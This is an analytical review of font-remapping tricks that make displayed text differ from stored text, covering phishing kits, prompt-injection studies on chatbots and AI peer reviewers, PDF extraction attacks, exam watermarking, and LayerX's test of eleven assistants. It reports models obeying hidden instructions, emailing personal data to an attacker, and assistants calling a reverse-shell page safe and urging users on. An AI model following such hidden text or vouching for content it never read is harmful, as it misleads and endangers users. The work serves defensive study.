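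The blogger argues that the PDF breaches the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C's standard for making sites usable by disabled people. The guidelines define text as a sequence of characters that software can determine and that expresses something in human language. The PDF's private codes have no meaning without the font, so the blogger treats the document as pictures of letters. On that reading, it fails criterion 1.1.1, which requires a text alternative for non-text content, and criterion 1.4.5, which requires real text wherever the technology can present it. The post cites no regulator who endorses this reading, but it follows closely from the definition. MacWright makes a similar complaint about the Cyrillic lookalikes, which often break screen readers. The Inclusive Lens adds that RMIT's policy commits the university to WCAG 2.2 at Level AA, which includes both criteria.

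Scrapers can read any plain text that a page offers to a screen reader, so it is hard to make the page accessible to blind readers without also helping scrapers. ShieldFont's makers try to solve this by hiding the decoys from screen readers and sending the real words encrypted. To decrypt them, the reader's browser has to solve a computational puzzle using JavaScript. The default puzzle is designed to take 14 seconds on a deliberately slow device, and Chrome on a desktop computer solves it in about 2.5 seconds. The browser stores the answer, so the reader doesn't have to wait on a second visit. A crawler would have to solve a puzzle for each new protected block.

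When the blogger behind The Inclusive Lens opened the demo in Chrome, VoiceOver read out the decoys, and the blogger could not find the promised notice or unlock button. The demo's stored text does contain a notice and a button marked "Uncover", so a different version or setting may explain the result. ShieldFont's README lists a separate problem: Safari, the default browser on Apple devices, ignores the attribute that should hide the decoys. The Inclusive Lens quotes the makers on the unlocking feature: "This makes a shielded page humane. It does not make it compliant." The makers advise against shielding any content that accessibility law covers, or any site that claims to conform to WCAG.

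### Phishing pages

Phishers need people to be able to read their text but security scanners not to. Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection*, from January 2019, describes a kit, or ready-made set of files for building fake sites, that imitated a major American bank. Customers saw an ordinary login page, but its text was stored in a simple letter cipher that a custom font in the stylesheet made readable. When Proofpoint's researchers copied text from the screen into a plain text file, they got the coded version.

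Earlier kits had also encoded their text, but they usually decoded it with a script that an analyst could find in the page. This kit had no such script. It also drew the bank's logo from code in the page, because a link to the real logo might have alerted the bank. Proofpoint first saw the kit in May 2018 and thought it might be older. The cipher was weak, and Proofpoint expected automated systems to decode it and detect the page easily. The method would therefore have worked best against scanners that searched for known phrases and did not examine the font.

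The news reached the W3C group that develops web font standards, where Levantovsky (2019), of the type company Monotype, called the font cipher a clever idea and asked whether the group had been too quick to dismiss digital signatures for fonts. A valid signature can show who issued a font and whether anyone has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the font displays the correct letters. A phisher can also sign a font.

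Sapaden, Dalla and colleagues describe a later case in *Phishing Campaign Leverages WOFF Obfuscation and Telegram Channels for Communication*. An email that appeared to come from the delivery company DHL led to a fake parcel-tracking page that asked for card details. The page used the same kind of font cipher, and its language, such as Spanish, English or Portuguese, depended on the visitor's location. From December 2020 until the report appeared, a detection system run by the security company FireEye found more than 100 web addresses with these pages.

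That figure counts addresses, and at least one domain on the published list accounts for several of them. It doesn't measure how many people saw the pages or gave up their card details. The font was only one of the campaign's defences. The server also refused visitors whose network names contained terms such as "google" and those who had already visited five times. Sapaden and colleagues concluded that the attackers were trying to block web crawlers, but their evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the font from that of the blocking.

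Both reports come from companies that sell phishing detection and describe only pages that those companies caught, so they can't show how often the method succeeds. They do show that criminals used remapped fonts on live sites by 2018 and again two years later, when Sapaden and colleagues still called the method rare.

In both cases, victims saw the words the phisher intended, and the page deceived them by falsely claiming to belong to a bank or a delivery company. The font hid evidence against that claim from the scanner. An AI agent that checked a link by reading only the page's stored text would miss similar evidence, and the security company LayerX has since demonstrated a related weakness in AI assistants.

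### Prompt injections on live pages

Proofpoint's kit and the DHL pages predate the current AI agents. In a 2026 analysis, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted prompt injections it had detected on live web pages by how the pages delivered them. Visible plain text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Another 19.8% were in HTML attributes, which hold settings for parts of a page, and 16.9% were in text that the stylesheet kept from displaying. Smaller shares used zero-sized text, text in the background colour or text beyond the edge of the screen.

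Font remapping is not among the named methods. The most similar ones appeared on one scam page, which advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some of these attempts used homoglyphs, invisible characters and the right-to-left trick that Sans AI also uses. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in real use.

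Attackers could still be using remapped fonts that Unit 42's survey missed. Unit 42 was looking for instructions to AI systems, and a decoy source like the car-park page doesn't need any. A font could also make an instruction display as an innocent sentence. The instruction would look like ordinary visible text in the HTML, so an analyst who did not compare it with the rendered page might classify it as visible plain text. In such a survey, the hidden notice in Sans AI's web output would probably count as an injection, since Unit 42 has categories for harmless anti-scraping messages and for attempts to make an AI refuse a page, but the remapped text beside it would not.

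The percentages are also shares of the injections that Unit 42 detected, so they don't show what proportion of web pages contain one. To estimate how common remapped fonts are, researchers would have to render a broad sample of pages with each site's own fonts and compare the visible text with the stored characters. They would also have to separate decoys from icon fonts and other harmless mismatches, and test whole words as well as single letters to catch a font like ShieldFont. None of these companies describes such a survey, so the known cases show that people use the technique, but not how often.

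## Controlled experiments with remapped fonts

In a controlled experiment, researchers know what a document stores and what it displays, so they can measure how often a remapped font misleads software. The first experiments, in 2017, targeted search engines, plagiarism checkers and the software that assigns reviewers to academic papers. In later experiments, researchers hid instructions to language models, and some models followed them in most trials. Most experiments used PDFs, which can embed fonts, so the results may not transfer directly to web pages.

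### Services that extract text

In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood and colleagues attacked three kinds of service that extracted text from PDFs. The services ignored the fonts and avoided OCR because it needed too much computing power.

Large academic conferences use software to match submissions with reviewers. It compares the frequent words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications. An author who wants a particular reviewer can store that person's usual terms in the file and use a remapped font to display the paper's real ones. For example, a paper on antennas could store "malware" wherever people see "antenna", and the software would be more likely to send it to a malware specialist.

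To test the attack, Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the assignment system of INFOCOM, a networking conference. They trained it on 2,094 recent papers by 114 committee members of a security conference, then tried to redirect 100 other papers. When they masked enough key words in a paper, the system matched it to the reviewer they chose. They also matched one paper to three chosen reviewers at once, which could allow colleagues to review each other's work.

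Markwood and colleagues' second target was Turnitin, which compares students' work with earlier documents. If a student submitted a copied essay with all its underlying text scrambled, Turnitin would find no similarity. That would look suspicious because honest essays share common phrases with other texts, so the researchers left some letters or words unscrambled. They tried this on ten published papers, aiming for a similarity score between 5% and 15%, and reported that the method made Turnitin ineffective.

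To test search engines, the researchers completely disguised five well-known papers. They wanted a search for a paper's own words to return a file that displayed something else, as a spammer might do to show advertisements. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the files and kept them, although Yahoo's spam filter seems to have caught them at first. Google also indexed the files, but the attack failed there and Google later removed them.

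However, Google may not be immune. *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong, 2025) describes an extended version of this work and lists Google among the search engines that indexed disguised documents. Google may have changed how it handles PDFs, or the researchers may have improved the attack. The extended version also includes attacks on QR codes and barcodes.

In *The Implications of Insecure Use of Fonts Against PDF Documents*, Xiong (2025) used real PDFs to investigate how an attacker could bypass a document's digital signature. The paper also evaluates the risks that malicious fonts pose to web-based email.

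The services in the 2017 experiments only compared words, whereas a language model can also treat stored text as a request.

### Hidden instructions in web pages and PDFs

Xiong and colleagues tested whether chatbots would carry out instructions that a font disguised as ordinary text. In one example, a PDF looks like a baseball report, but its stored text contains an instruction to the chatbot. The chatbot summarises the game normally at first, then follows the instruction and switches to biased political comment when the user asks for a more detailed analysis.

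The experiment used two kinds of instruction, one meant to make the chatbot repeat a corporate slogan and the other to make it express a political view. Xiong and colleagues placed the instructions in web pages and PDFs and tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic.

Instructions succeeded more often in PDFs than in HTML. Slogans succeeded 70% of the time in PDFs and 47% in HTML, and political content succeeded 63% of the time in PDFs and 20% in HTML. The 63% rate includes further attempts after the first, which succeeded 50% of the time.

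All four main percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 30, which suggests about 30 trials for each. If so, the slogans succeeded 21 times in PDFs and 14 times in HTML, a gap that could be chance. The political gap, 19 successes in PDFs and 6 in HTML, is much less likely to be chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that HTML markup interferes with the instructions. But a chatbot may use different software to fetch a web page and to open an uploaded PDF, and the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

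They also scanned the fonts with 60 antivirus products, and none flagged any of them. This is unsurprising, since a remapped font doesn't need to contain harmful code.

A second experiment tested whether hidden instructions could make a model leak personal information. Xiong and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to a Gmail tool that could send messages without the user approving each one. The chat history contained invented personal details, and an uploaded document contained a hidden instruction to email some of them to an attacker. The researchers ran 60 tests for each type of data under each condition.

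When the instruction was blunt and the user had not previously asked the model to send an email, the model sent ages in 67% of tests, names in 50%, phone numbers in 43% and locations in 30%. It never sent Social Security or credit card numbers. Rates for the less sensitive data rose if the user had already asked the model to send a legitimate email. Instructions that resembled an ordinary request also worked more often, and the model then sent Social Security numbers in 20% of tests and card numbers in 30%.

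Xiong and colleagues used a regression to estimate the separate effect of each factor and found a clear effect only for the sensitivity of the data. The estimated effect of wording was small and easily explained by chance (p = 0.755), although they call the wording decisive. The regression result is hard to reconcile with the raw percentages, in which the disguised requests did better for every type of data.

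When the model refused to send a card number, the hidden instruction had still reached it through the remapped font. The attack failed because the model recognised the request and judged it unsafe.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment on academic peer review. Three of the researchers had also worked on the chatbot study, so the two experiments aren't fully independent. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two major AI conferences. Each model reviewed the original papers and then versions containing one instruction to give only a positive review. The instruction was at the top, disguised as a copyright line.

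The main results cover papers that the same model had scored below 8 out of 10 in their original form. Li and colleagues report that the hidden instruction raised Gemini-3-Flash's scores for about 76% of these papers, but GPT-5.4's scores for only 9.5%. The Gemini figure seems slightly too high, since their rates for individual conferences range from 73.3% to 74.3%, which implies about 74% overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4, with rates between 9% and 13%. Results for a single model could also vary widely. With GPT-4o-mini, scores rose for 96% of the low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 and 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

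The contrast between Gemini and GPT-5.4 comes partly from GPT-5.4's harsher scoring. GPT-5.4 gave about 94% of the original papers less than 8, while Gemini-3-Flash gave only about 29% such a score. The 74% for Gemini and 9.5% for GPT-5.4 are shares of these low-scoring papers, so they describe different groups. As a share of all the papers, the low scorers whose scores rose amount to about 21% with Gemini-3-Flash and 9% with GPT-5.4. Gemini is still easier to influence on this measure, but the gap is much smaller.

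Some scores might also have risen without any instruction. Commercial models can give slightly different answers to the same input even at their most predictable setting, and if a model gives a paper an unusually low score once, its next score will tend to be higher. Li and colleagues compared the altered papers with only one set of reviews of the originals, so they can't show how often a second ordinary review would have raised the score. Such variation hardly matters for a rate of 74%, but it could account for much of GPT-5.4's 9.5%.

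The same problem affects another of their measures, the share of papers whose reviews listed fewer weaknesses with the instruction. GPT-5.4 listed fewer for roughly a third of papers, though its scores seldom rose. Li and colleagues interpret such drops as softer criticism, but the number of weaknesses listed probably varies between runs, so it would sometimes fall even without the instruction.

They also counted how many papers rose to 8 or above, which they treat as an acceptance-level score. With Gemini-3-Flash, between 63% and 69% of the low-scoring papers at each conference did. But the ICLR scale only permits scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the next score above 6 is 8, and even a slight improvement can move a paper to the acceptance level.

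### Placement, repetition and newer models

The two studies differ on which hidden instructions work best. The table compares their results. The placement and repetition figures in the right-hand column come from a separate test of Gemini-3-Flash on ICLR 2023 papers.

**Factors that affected success**

| Factor | Xiong and colleagues: chatbot answers | Li and colleagues: paper reviews |
|---|---|---|
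| Placement | For slogans, 40% at the top and 20% at the bottom | 73% at the top and 91% at the bottom |
| Repetition | 10% with one copy, rising to as much as 50% with more | 58% with one copy and 47–52% with three to nine |
| Newer models | GPT-4.1 was the easiest to influence | Newer GPT models were harder to influence; three Gemini models stayed at 73–79% |

The later placement results, from the review study, are probably more reliable. The percentages in the chatbot study rise in steps of ten, which suggests ten trials for each position. If so, there were four successes at the top and two at the bottom. The percentages in the review study fit a sample of about 80 papers, so the gap between top and bottom in that study is unlikely to be due to chance. But the best position may depend on the task. A chatbot summarising a news story may give more weight to the opening, while a reviewer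 model reads the end of the paper shortly before it writes its score.

Repetition may help only when a single copy usually fails. One copy worked in 10% of the chatbot trials, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the review test, one copy worked for more than half the papers, and the slightly lower rates with extra copies could be noise.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that better language skills may make a model more vulnerable. Their evidence is that the newer GPT-4.1 followed 77% of the slogan instructions and 80% of the political ones, while the older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had rates of 50% and 39%. But the models come from different companies, so the difference could reflect how each company trains its models.

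In Li and colleagues' data, the success rate across the three conferences combined fell with successive OpenAI models, from about 68% with GPT-4o-mini to 45% with GPT-4.1-mini and 15% with GPT-5-mini. Google's models showed no such improvement between June 2025 and May 2026. In these results, a model's maker predicts its resistance better than its age does.

The wording of the instruction had the largest effect. In the test on Gemini-3-Flash, an instruction to give a top score raised the score of every low-scoring paper, while an instruction not to mention negatives raised the scores of only 37% of them. Both instructions were hidden the same way, so the font can't explain the difference.

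### Concealment and obedience

In these experiments, the font hides an instruction from people but doesn't change the characters that a text-reading agent receives. All else being equal, the agent should follow the instruction equally often whether the screen shows the instruction itself or a copyright notice. The success rates therefore mostly measure how readily a model follows instructions that it finds in a document.

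Neither study compared the remapped instruction with the same instruction in the same place in an ordinary, readable font, so neither measured the effect of the font itself. Li and colleagues compared altered papers with originals that had no instruction. Their comparison shows that adding the instruction changed the reviews, but not that the font made the instruction more persuasive.

Later benchmarks such as *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) also can't show whether models obey hidden text more often than visible text. *CrackedPDFs* contains 29,322 PDFs for testing software that detects hidden instructions. It pairs each altered file with a harmless one made from the same document, and it excludes combinations that would have left the instruction in plain view.

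The missing comparison would also help show how a service reads documents. A model that obeyed visible and disguised instructions equally often would probably be relying on the stored text, while one that obeyed only the visible instructions would probably be reading an image of the page. Without this comparison, a low success rate could mean either that the model read the instruction and ignored it or that the software that prepared the document never passed it on.

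Concealment still matters to an attacker, because a person who saw an instruction to praise a paper would probably remove it or report the author. A remapped font could hide the instruction from that person and so help it reach the model. The attack still fails unless the model follows the instruction, whereas a decoy source like the car-park page works if the model accepts its text as true.

### False text without instructions

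Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested which statements models treat as true, using PDFs that contained harmless false statements and no commands. One version of the trick uses ToUnicode, a table that PDFs can include but web pages can't. It specifies the characters that software gets when it extracts text. The table is meant to make documents searchable and accessible and doesn't affect how the letters look, so someone can change what software extracts without changing the visible text.

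This was one of 25 methods that Liu and Ming found for making a PDF's extracted text differ from its appearance. Others used invisible text, or stored visible words in a different order from the one people read. Liu and Ming tried each method on seven commercial AI services through the services' programming interfaces, asking for a short summary or the answer to a simple question. For summaries, an attack counted as successful only if the model presented the false statement as part of the document, not if it just warned about hidden text.

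Every service gave some false answers. The number of methods that worked at least once in ten tries ranged from 12 with Gemini 3 to 21 with GPT-5.4. Of the 69 combinations of service and method that produced a false summary, 65 did so in at least eight of the ten tries. For questions, 96 of 100 such combinations were as consistent.

As a control, Liu and Ming removed the trick from each document, kept the visible text and the request the same, and repeated the test 1,260 times. The false statement never appeared, so the earlier false answers came from the altered extraction, not from the models guessing or misreading the page.

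The results for GPT-5.4 show why researchers should test separately whether a model follows hidden instructions and whether it accepts false statements. In the peer-review study, it seldom raised a score in response to a hidden instruction, but in Liu and Ming's tests, it repeated false statements from PDFs with an altered ToUnicode table. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different documents and may have supplied them differently. Still, the results fit the difference between the tasks, since a model can learn to distrust a sentence that tells it what to do, but a false date or price looks like any other fact.

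In one comparison, the same 15 methods worked on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though the models differ considerably in ability. Liu and Ming conclude that the shared software for opening PDFs mattered more than the model. Three methods that had worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on GPT-5.5, but all three involved text that was off the page or too small to see, and the altered ToUnicode table still worked.

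The way a service reads the file can matter even when the model has the same name. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 methods through its programming interface but to none in its web chat when the document had one page. The web chat also resisted all 25 methods when Liu and Ming added filler to make the document 40 or 80 pages long, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The web chat most likely read short documents as images and switched to extracted text for long ones, perhaps to save money. Users saw no sign of the change.

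These findings agree with Luo and colleagues' results for remapped PDFs. Together, the two studies are better evidence about decoy sources than the studies of hidden instructions. Both concern PDFs, and several of the methods have no direct equivalent on a web page. But a text-reading agent on the web usually ignores the font, so a remapped font should mislead it at least as easily.

### Exam papers that mislead chatbots

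Teachers could use the same mismatch to catch students who give their exams to a chatbot. *INTEGRITYSHIELD* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alters an exam PDF without changing how it looks. The system combines remapped characters with invisible text and text outside the visible page, all meant to lead AI models to a particular wrong answer for each question. If a student's answers match many of the planted ones, the teacher has a reason to follow up, for example with a short oral test.

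Shekhar and colleagues tested the system on 30 exams with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered 94% to 97% of questions correctly on the original files and 3% to 8% on the altered ones. The researchers also tested character remapping by itself, using the method from Xiong and colleagues. Remapping alone prevented the models from giving usable answers on 82% to 86% of the exams, nearly as many as the full system's 90% to 94%. It did not depend on the models obeying instructions, because it altered the questions themselves.

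Some of the reported figures are hard to interpret. With 30 exams, each one should count for 3.3 percentage points, so a rate such as 86.3% is impossible unless the researchers ran the exams several times. They also report that the strongest version blocked usable answers on 92% to 94% of exams, while 91% to 93% of answers matched the planted ones. Both can be true only if the second figure covers the few exams that the models did answer, or if they come from separate runs. In their worked example, the researchers describe answer A as incorrect but also list it as correct. The large drop in accuracy suggests that the method works, but the precise rates need confirmation.

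The system could also harm honest students. A blind student's screen reader might read out the altered questions, and the student's answers could then match the planted ones. Shekhar and colleagues say their tests did not cover screen readers. They treat a match as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of cheating, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whether people notice

None of these experiments with language models reports testing whether ordinary readers notice the disguise. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that future work should assess stealth more thoroughly. Li and colleagues call their hidden instruction visually indistinguishable from legitimate content, but they base this on how the method works. Liu and Ming inspected the pages themselves and recruited no participants. Shekhar and colleagues checked that the altered exams looked the same in several common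 PDF viewers, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian used OCR to check that their instructions stayed hidden.

Such checks are probably enough for some methods. Changing only a ToUnicode table leaves every visible letter as it was, so a reader sees nothing unusual. Li and colleagues' method, however, adds a line to the page. An unexpected copyright notice at the top of a paper may look odd to an experienced reviewer, although many would probably ignore it.

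Researchers could test whether people notice remapped fonts by giving them a mix of altered and unaltered documents and an ordinary task, such as reviewing a paper, then asking whether anything looked wrong. Participants would need to be free to search and copy the text as they normally do, because someone who pastes a disguised sentence into their notes may discover the underlying text by accident.

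## Tests of AI assistants and agents on the market

Someone who asks a chatbot about a web page usually can't tell whether it reads the page's code or a picture of the screen. Two small tests give some idea of how finished products handle disguised text. In December 2025, the security company LayerX asked eleven AI assistants about a disguised web page. In 2026, Tritium and a group of lawyers gave AI platforms contracts whose stored terms differed from the visible ones.

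### A page that eleven assistants called safe

LayerX built a web page styled as fan fiction about the video game BioShock. Visitors saw a large green message promising an "easter egg", or hidden extra, to anyone who typed certain commands into their computer. The commands would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else control the machine.

Most of the page's underlying text was harmless fan fiction in plain English, and the rest was a block of what looked like random letters and digits. A custom font applied to the whole page displayed the random characters as the green message. The stylesheet shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and matched its colour to the background. The same font displayed the fan fiction as gibberish, so a visitor who zoomed in and highlighted it would still have been unable to read it.

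The green message therefore had a scrambled source, and the hidden fan fiction gave an assistant coherent text to read instead. This has a similar effect to a decoy source, but the page is much easier to build because the two texts sit in different places. They don't need to match in length, and the designer avoids the conflicts between repeated letters that make long decoys awkward.

LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All of them missed the green message and told the user that the page posed no security concern. Prompts written to help them detect the threat made no difference. In many cases, the assistant even encouraged the user to follow the steps.

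That encouragement is the most worrying part of the result, because an assistant with only the stored text could not have read the steps it recommended. It could have accurately answered, without rendering anything, that part of the page was unreadable. LayerX recommends that assistants that can't compare the text with the screen avoid statements such as "the page is safe".

The assistants might also have been able to decode the block. LayerX calls the font a simple substitution cipher, which a solver can break if the text is long enough, although LayerX also says that nobody can decode the block without the font's mapping. The visible message, as printed in Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), has roughly 100 letters of ordinary English besides the commands. A solver needs only 28 or so if each letter has one code, but 135 if each has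 four, and LayerX doesn't say how many codes its font used. The page also contained a readable story, and the assistants apparently treated the block as noise.

A stylesheet that hides most of a page's words is unusual, but this clue was available only to assistants that received the page's full code. LayerX doesn't report whether each assistant received the full code or only the extracted words.

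### The scope of LayerX's claim

LayerX says that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", but according to its own footnote, it tested only "non-agentic" assistants. It defines these as assistants that fetch and parse HTML but don't fully render the page or analyse the font's mapping. An assistant built that way can't directly see the green message, so its failure follows almost entirely from the definition.

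The test suggests that eleven well-known products answered questions about a page's safety without checking how the page looks to people. Some, including Dia and Brave's Leo, are built into browsers that had already rendered the page for the user. But the test provides no evidence about agents that read screenshots. A screenshot of this page would have shown little except the green message.

LayerX used a single page and doesn't give model versions or say how many times it questioned each assistant. The missing trial counts matter less for the main result than they would in most experiments, because an assistant that never receives the visible text will miss it every time unless it breaks the cipher. They are a bigger problem for the finding that assistants encouraged users to go ahead, because a model's wording varies between attempts and LayerX's "many cases" could mean several assistants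 or repeated answers from two or three.

The report also doesn't describe a control page with the same commands in an ordinary font. Most of the assistants would probably have warned about a plainly written reverse shell, but without that comparison it isn't certain that the font caused all eleven failures. A page with the scrambled block but no fan fiction would have been useful too. If the assistants had admitted that they couldn't read that page, it would have shown that the harmless story reassured them in the original test.

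LayerX sells browser security to businesses, so it benefits if customers believe that AI assistants need outside protection. That is a reason to be wary of the claim about every AI system. It casts less doubt on the basic result, which fits what is known about text-reading agents, and LayerX published the demonstration page's address so that others could try it.

News coverage in March 2026 brought the result to a wider audience but added no evidence. SC Media's *Novel font-rendering attack prevents AI assistants from detecting illicit code* summarises another outlet's article about LayerX's test, and Malwarebytes retells LayerX's findings from the same test with safety advice.

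The results describe the products as they were in December 2025. Newer models alone may not have changed the outcome, because the software that feeds the page to the model may matter more than the model, as in Liu and Ming's tests of disguised PDFs. Given only the stored text, a stronger model would probably still call LayerX's page safe unless it tried to solve the cipher. Even a weaker model might notice the danger if the product sent it screenshots. Anyone repeating the test would need to record which model each product used and how it read the page.

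### The vendors' replies

LayerX reported its findings to the vendors in mid-December 2025 and later published seven replies, none of them from the makers of Fellou, Genspark, Leo or Sigma.

**Replies to LayerX's report**

| Vendor | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted on 17 December 2025 | Opened a case with its security response centre |
| Google | Accepted on 17 December as high priority; closed on 27 January 2026 | Found no scenario with significant harm to users; the attack relied too much on social engineering |
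| Anthropic | Closed on 16 December | Its programme excludes social engineering and problems with the content of prompts and answers |
| OpenAI | Closed on 17 December | The report lacked the required impact, and the programme excludes issues of this kind |
| Perplexity | Closed on 17 December | This is a known limitation of language models that process web content, and the user has to run the commands |
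| xAI | Closed on 17 December | Model issues belong in a separate reporting channel |
| Dia | Closed on 16 December | Prompt injections count only if they automatically steal sensitive data or take unauthorised actions |

LayerX says Microsoft was the only vendor to address the issue fully and to ask for the whole 90 days before publication. LayerX doesn't describe Microsoft's change or report a new test of Copilot. Copilot might now render pages, or it might only give more cautious answers about text it can't read. SC Media says only that Microsoft moved to fix the problem.

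Google treated the report as high priority for almost six weeks. When it closed the case, it invited LayerX to send a scenario with greater impact. LayerX suggests, without offering evidence, that Google may have backed away because a fix would take too much effort.

The vendors mainly argue that the attack depends on social engineering, or persuading a person to do something harmful. The assistant doesn't give the attacker any data or run the commands, which do nothing until the user types them. Perplexity compared this to reading bad advice on a website and choosing to follow it.

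The page's design partly supports the vendors. Malwarebytes compares the attack to ClickFix scams, which trick people into infecting their own devices, often by running a command that the site has put on their clipboard. On LayerX's page, a visitor who copied the green text would get scrambled characters that would not work as a command. The victim would have to type the command by hand, and some people would give up or make a mistake.

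The attack would also work without a custom font, because the attacker could put the same instructions in a picture, and an assistant that read only the page's text would miss them. This supports Perplexity's view that the problem is a general limitation in how assistants read the web. A fix aimed only at fonts would therefore leave the assistants exposed.

Perplexity's comparison leaves out that the user in LayerX's scenario asked the assistant because they were already suspicious of the page. Someone may ignore bad advice on a website, but they have less reason to do so after a trusted assistant tells them it is safe. LayerX adds that companies are building assistants into their security work, where staff may use them to check web pages for threats. Malwarebytes, which also sells security products, acknowledges that the attack relies on social engineering but calls the vendors' responses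 disappointing because such tactics are so effective.

The vendors were mostly deciding whether the report counted as a vulnerability under the rules of their reporting programmes. Those rules tend to focus on attacks that steal data or take control of something, so the rejections are defensible, and xAI's reply was partly a referral. But an assistant that tells a worried user that instructions it hasn't read are safe has a bad fault, even if the fault falls outside a security programme and the user makes the final mistake.

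Malwarebytes advises people to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking it to interpret the page. On LayerX's page, the pasted text would be gibberish. This would reveal that something was wrong, but to get a useful answer, the user would have to type out the visible command or send a screenshot.

### Contracts with disguised terms

Noroboto began with a software bug. Drew Miller of Tritium was replacing the program's PDF software in 2026 when a test failed on a passage from *The Art of War*. The page displayed a joined "tt", but the file had no standard character for it, so the letters disappeared when Miller copied the text. The old software also dropped them. The mismatch was accidental, but it made Miller wonder whether someone could create one deliberately to gain an advantage in a legal dispute or negotiation.

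Miller recruited a team from LegalQuants, which Legal Talk Network's *Jamie Tso* describes as a network of lawyers, legal professionals and law students who build their own technology. With help from ChatGPT 5.4, the team built a working prototype within a few hours. They then prepared contracts in which all or part of the text was scrambled, or a decoy replaced a term. They made each contract as both a PDF and a Word (DOCX) file.

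Leading models with extended reasoning and access to software tools could read the fully scrambled contract by rendering it as an image and running OCR on it. Tritium had switched to four codes per letter, which seemed to stop models from solving the text as a cipher.

Free versions of chatbots did much worse. They often failed to summarise the scrambled contract, and some invented its contents. One named "Google, Inc." as the party disclosing confidential information. Scrambled text can therefore mislead a user, as a decoy can, although whoever scrambled it can't choose what the chatbot invents.

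A Word file records which text is a heading, a paragraph or a table cell, and OCR loses much of that structure even when it reads the text correctly. Tritium points out that a lawyer's software might then be unable to suggest edits directly in the document, which an opponent could count as a partial success.

The partly scrambled contract hid the words "successors and assigns", and the team asked whether anything in it extended the confidentiality duty to successors or assigns. Some platforms, especially inexpensive ones, answered incorrectly when given the Word file. Tritium also says in the same post that partial scrambling fools even the best models. The claim about some platforms is more reliable because it refers to a specific question and file.

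The question also made the test easier than an ordinary review because it named the hidden words. A model that found gibberish in the confidentiality clause therefore had a strong hint about what might be there. A lawyer who asked only for a summary of the client's duties would have given the model less reason to investigate.

The decoy, which displayed "Maryland" as the governing law but stored "Delaware", misled the most systems. Every platform Tritium tested reported Delaware when given the Word file, and most did when given the PDF. Tritium names few of the platforms and doesn't say how many it tested or how often it tried each one. The result shows that the attack can work on products people use, but not how often it succeeds.

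The difference between the two formats probably comes from how the products open files. A program can read the text directly from a Word file but needs extra software to lay out the pages. A PDF already has fixed pages, and some services turn them into images, as Gemini's web chat probably does with short PDFs.

Some legal products may avoid the problem by using OCR on every file. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, the company's assistant CoCounsel does this with imported Word and PDF documents, so it captures only visible text. The article responds to a Connecticut case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, in which a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions to AI reviewers in tiny white text. A person spotted the instructions, and the judge likened them to an improper private communication with the court.

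Thomson Reuters doesn't discuss fonts, and its statement describes its own product, so CoCounsel's performance on the Maryland contract remains uncertain. OCR would find "Maryland" only if the software that turned the Word file into an image used the font embedded in the file. If the software substituted an ordinary font, the image would show "Delaware", and OCR would read that instead.

A week after the first Noroboto post, van der Slikke-Kirillov published *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, which describes a PDF that displays a settlement of $1,400,000 but yields $400 when software extracts the text. The visible letters come from a standard font, and the false amount comes from the ToUnicode table, the type of table Liu and Ming also altered. Companies increasingly use language models to sort documents, for instance to assign minor matters to junior staff or decide who must approve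 a payment. A settlement recorded as $400 could go to the wrong person before anyone opens the file.

Tritium also has a commercial interest in these findings. Several law firms that rely heavily on AI were considering its software, and the post presents a font check designed for that software. However, the team published its example contracts, so others can test the main claim.

Making a disguised contract is riskier than making a malicious web page, because the other party knows who sent the contract and the file preserves the evidence. Tritium acknowledges that some people would call it fraudulent to hide a term in order to mislead, but takes no position. The victim's situation could be awkward too, since they relied on a chatbot that said "Delaware" and signed a contract that visibly said "Maryland".

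### Why agents may trust plausible text

Tritium and its collaborators suggest that AI agents are "lazy". An agent uses a file's text if it is readable, because rendering the pages and running OCR takes more computation. It looks for another method when the file yields only gibberish. The group also expects agents to be less likely to check long documents than short ones.

It is harsh to call an agent "lazy" for reading only the stored text, because the stored and visible text match in nearly every contract. Rendering every file would take a lot of computing and catch very few disguises. A person who received the contract as plain text would have no reason to doubt "Delaware" either.

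The contract results fit the explanation but don't show why gibberish makes an agent look again. The agent may treat the gibberish as a sign that the whole file is unreliable, or it may try another tool only because it can't answer from the text it has. The partly scrambled contract helps to separate the two, because it contained gibberish but left enough readable text for an answer. An agent that treated the file as unreliable would have rendered the page, whereas one that only lacked an answer could have read the remaining clauses and said that nothing extended the duty. Some platforms got this contract wrong, which suggests that a little gibberish does not always prompt a second look.

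LayerX's page also placed readable text beside gibberish, and the assistants ignored the gibberish. But those assistants didn't render pages, so they may have had no way to see how the gibberish appeared on screen. In Mixfont's *Ghost Font*, GPT and Claude models read a decoy message in a video and missed the moving message that people could see. This parallel is also imperfect, because the models had trouble reading the moving message even without a decoy.

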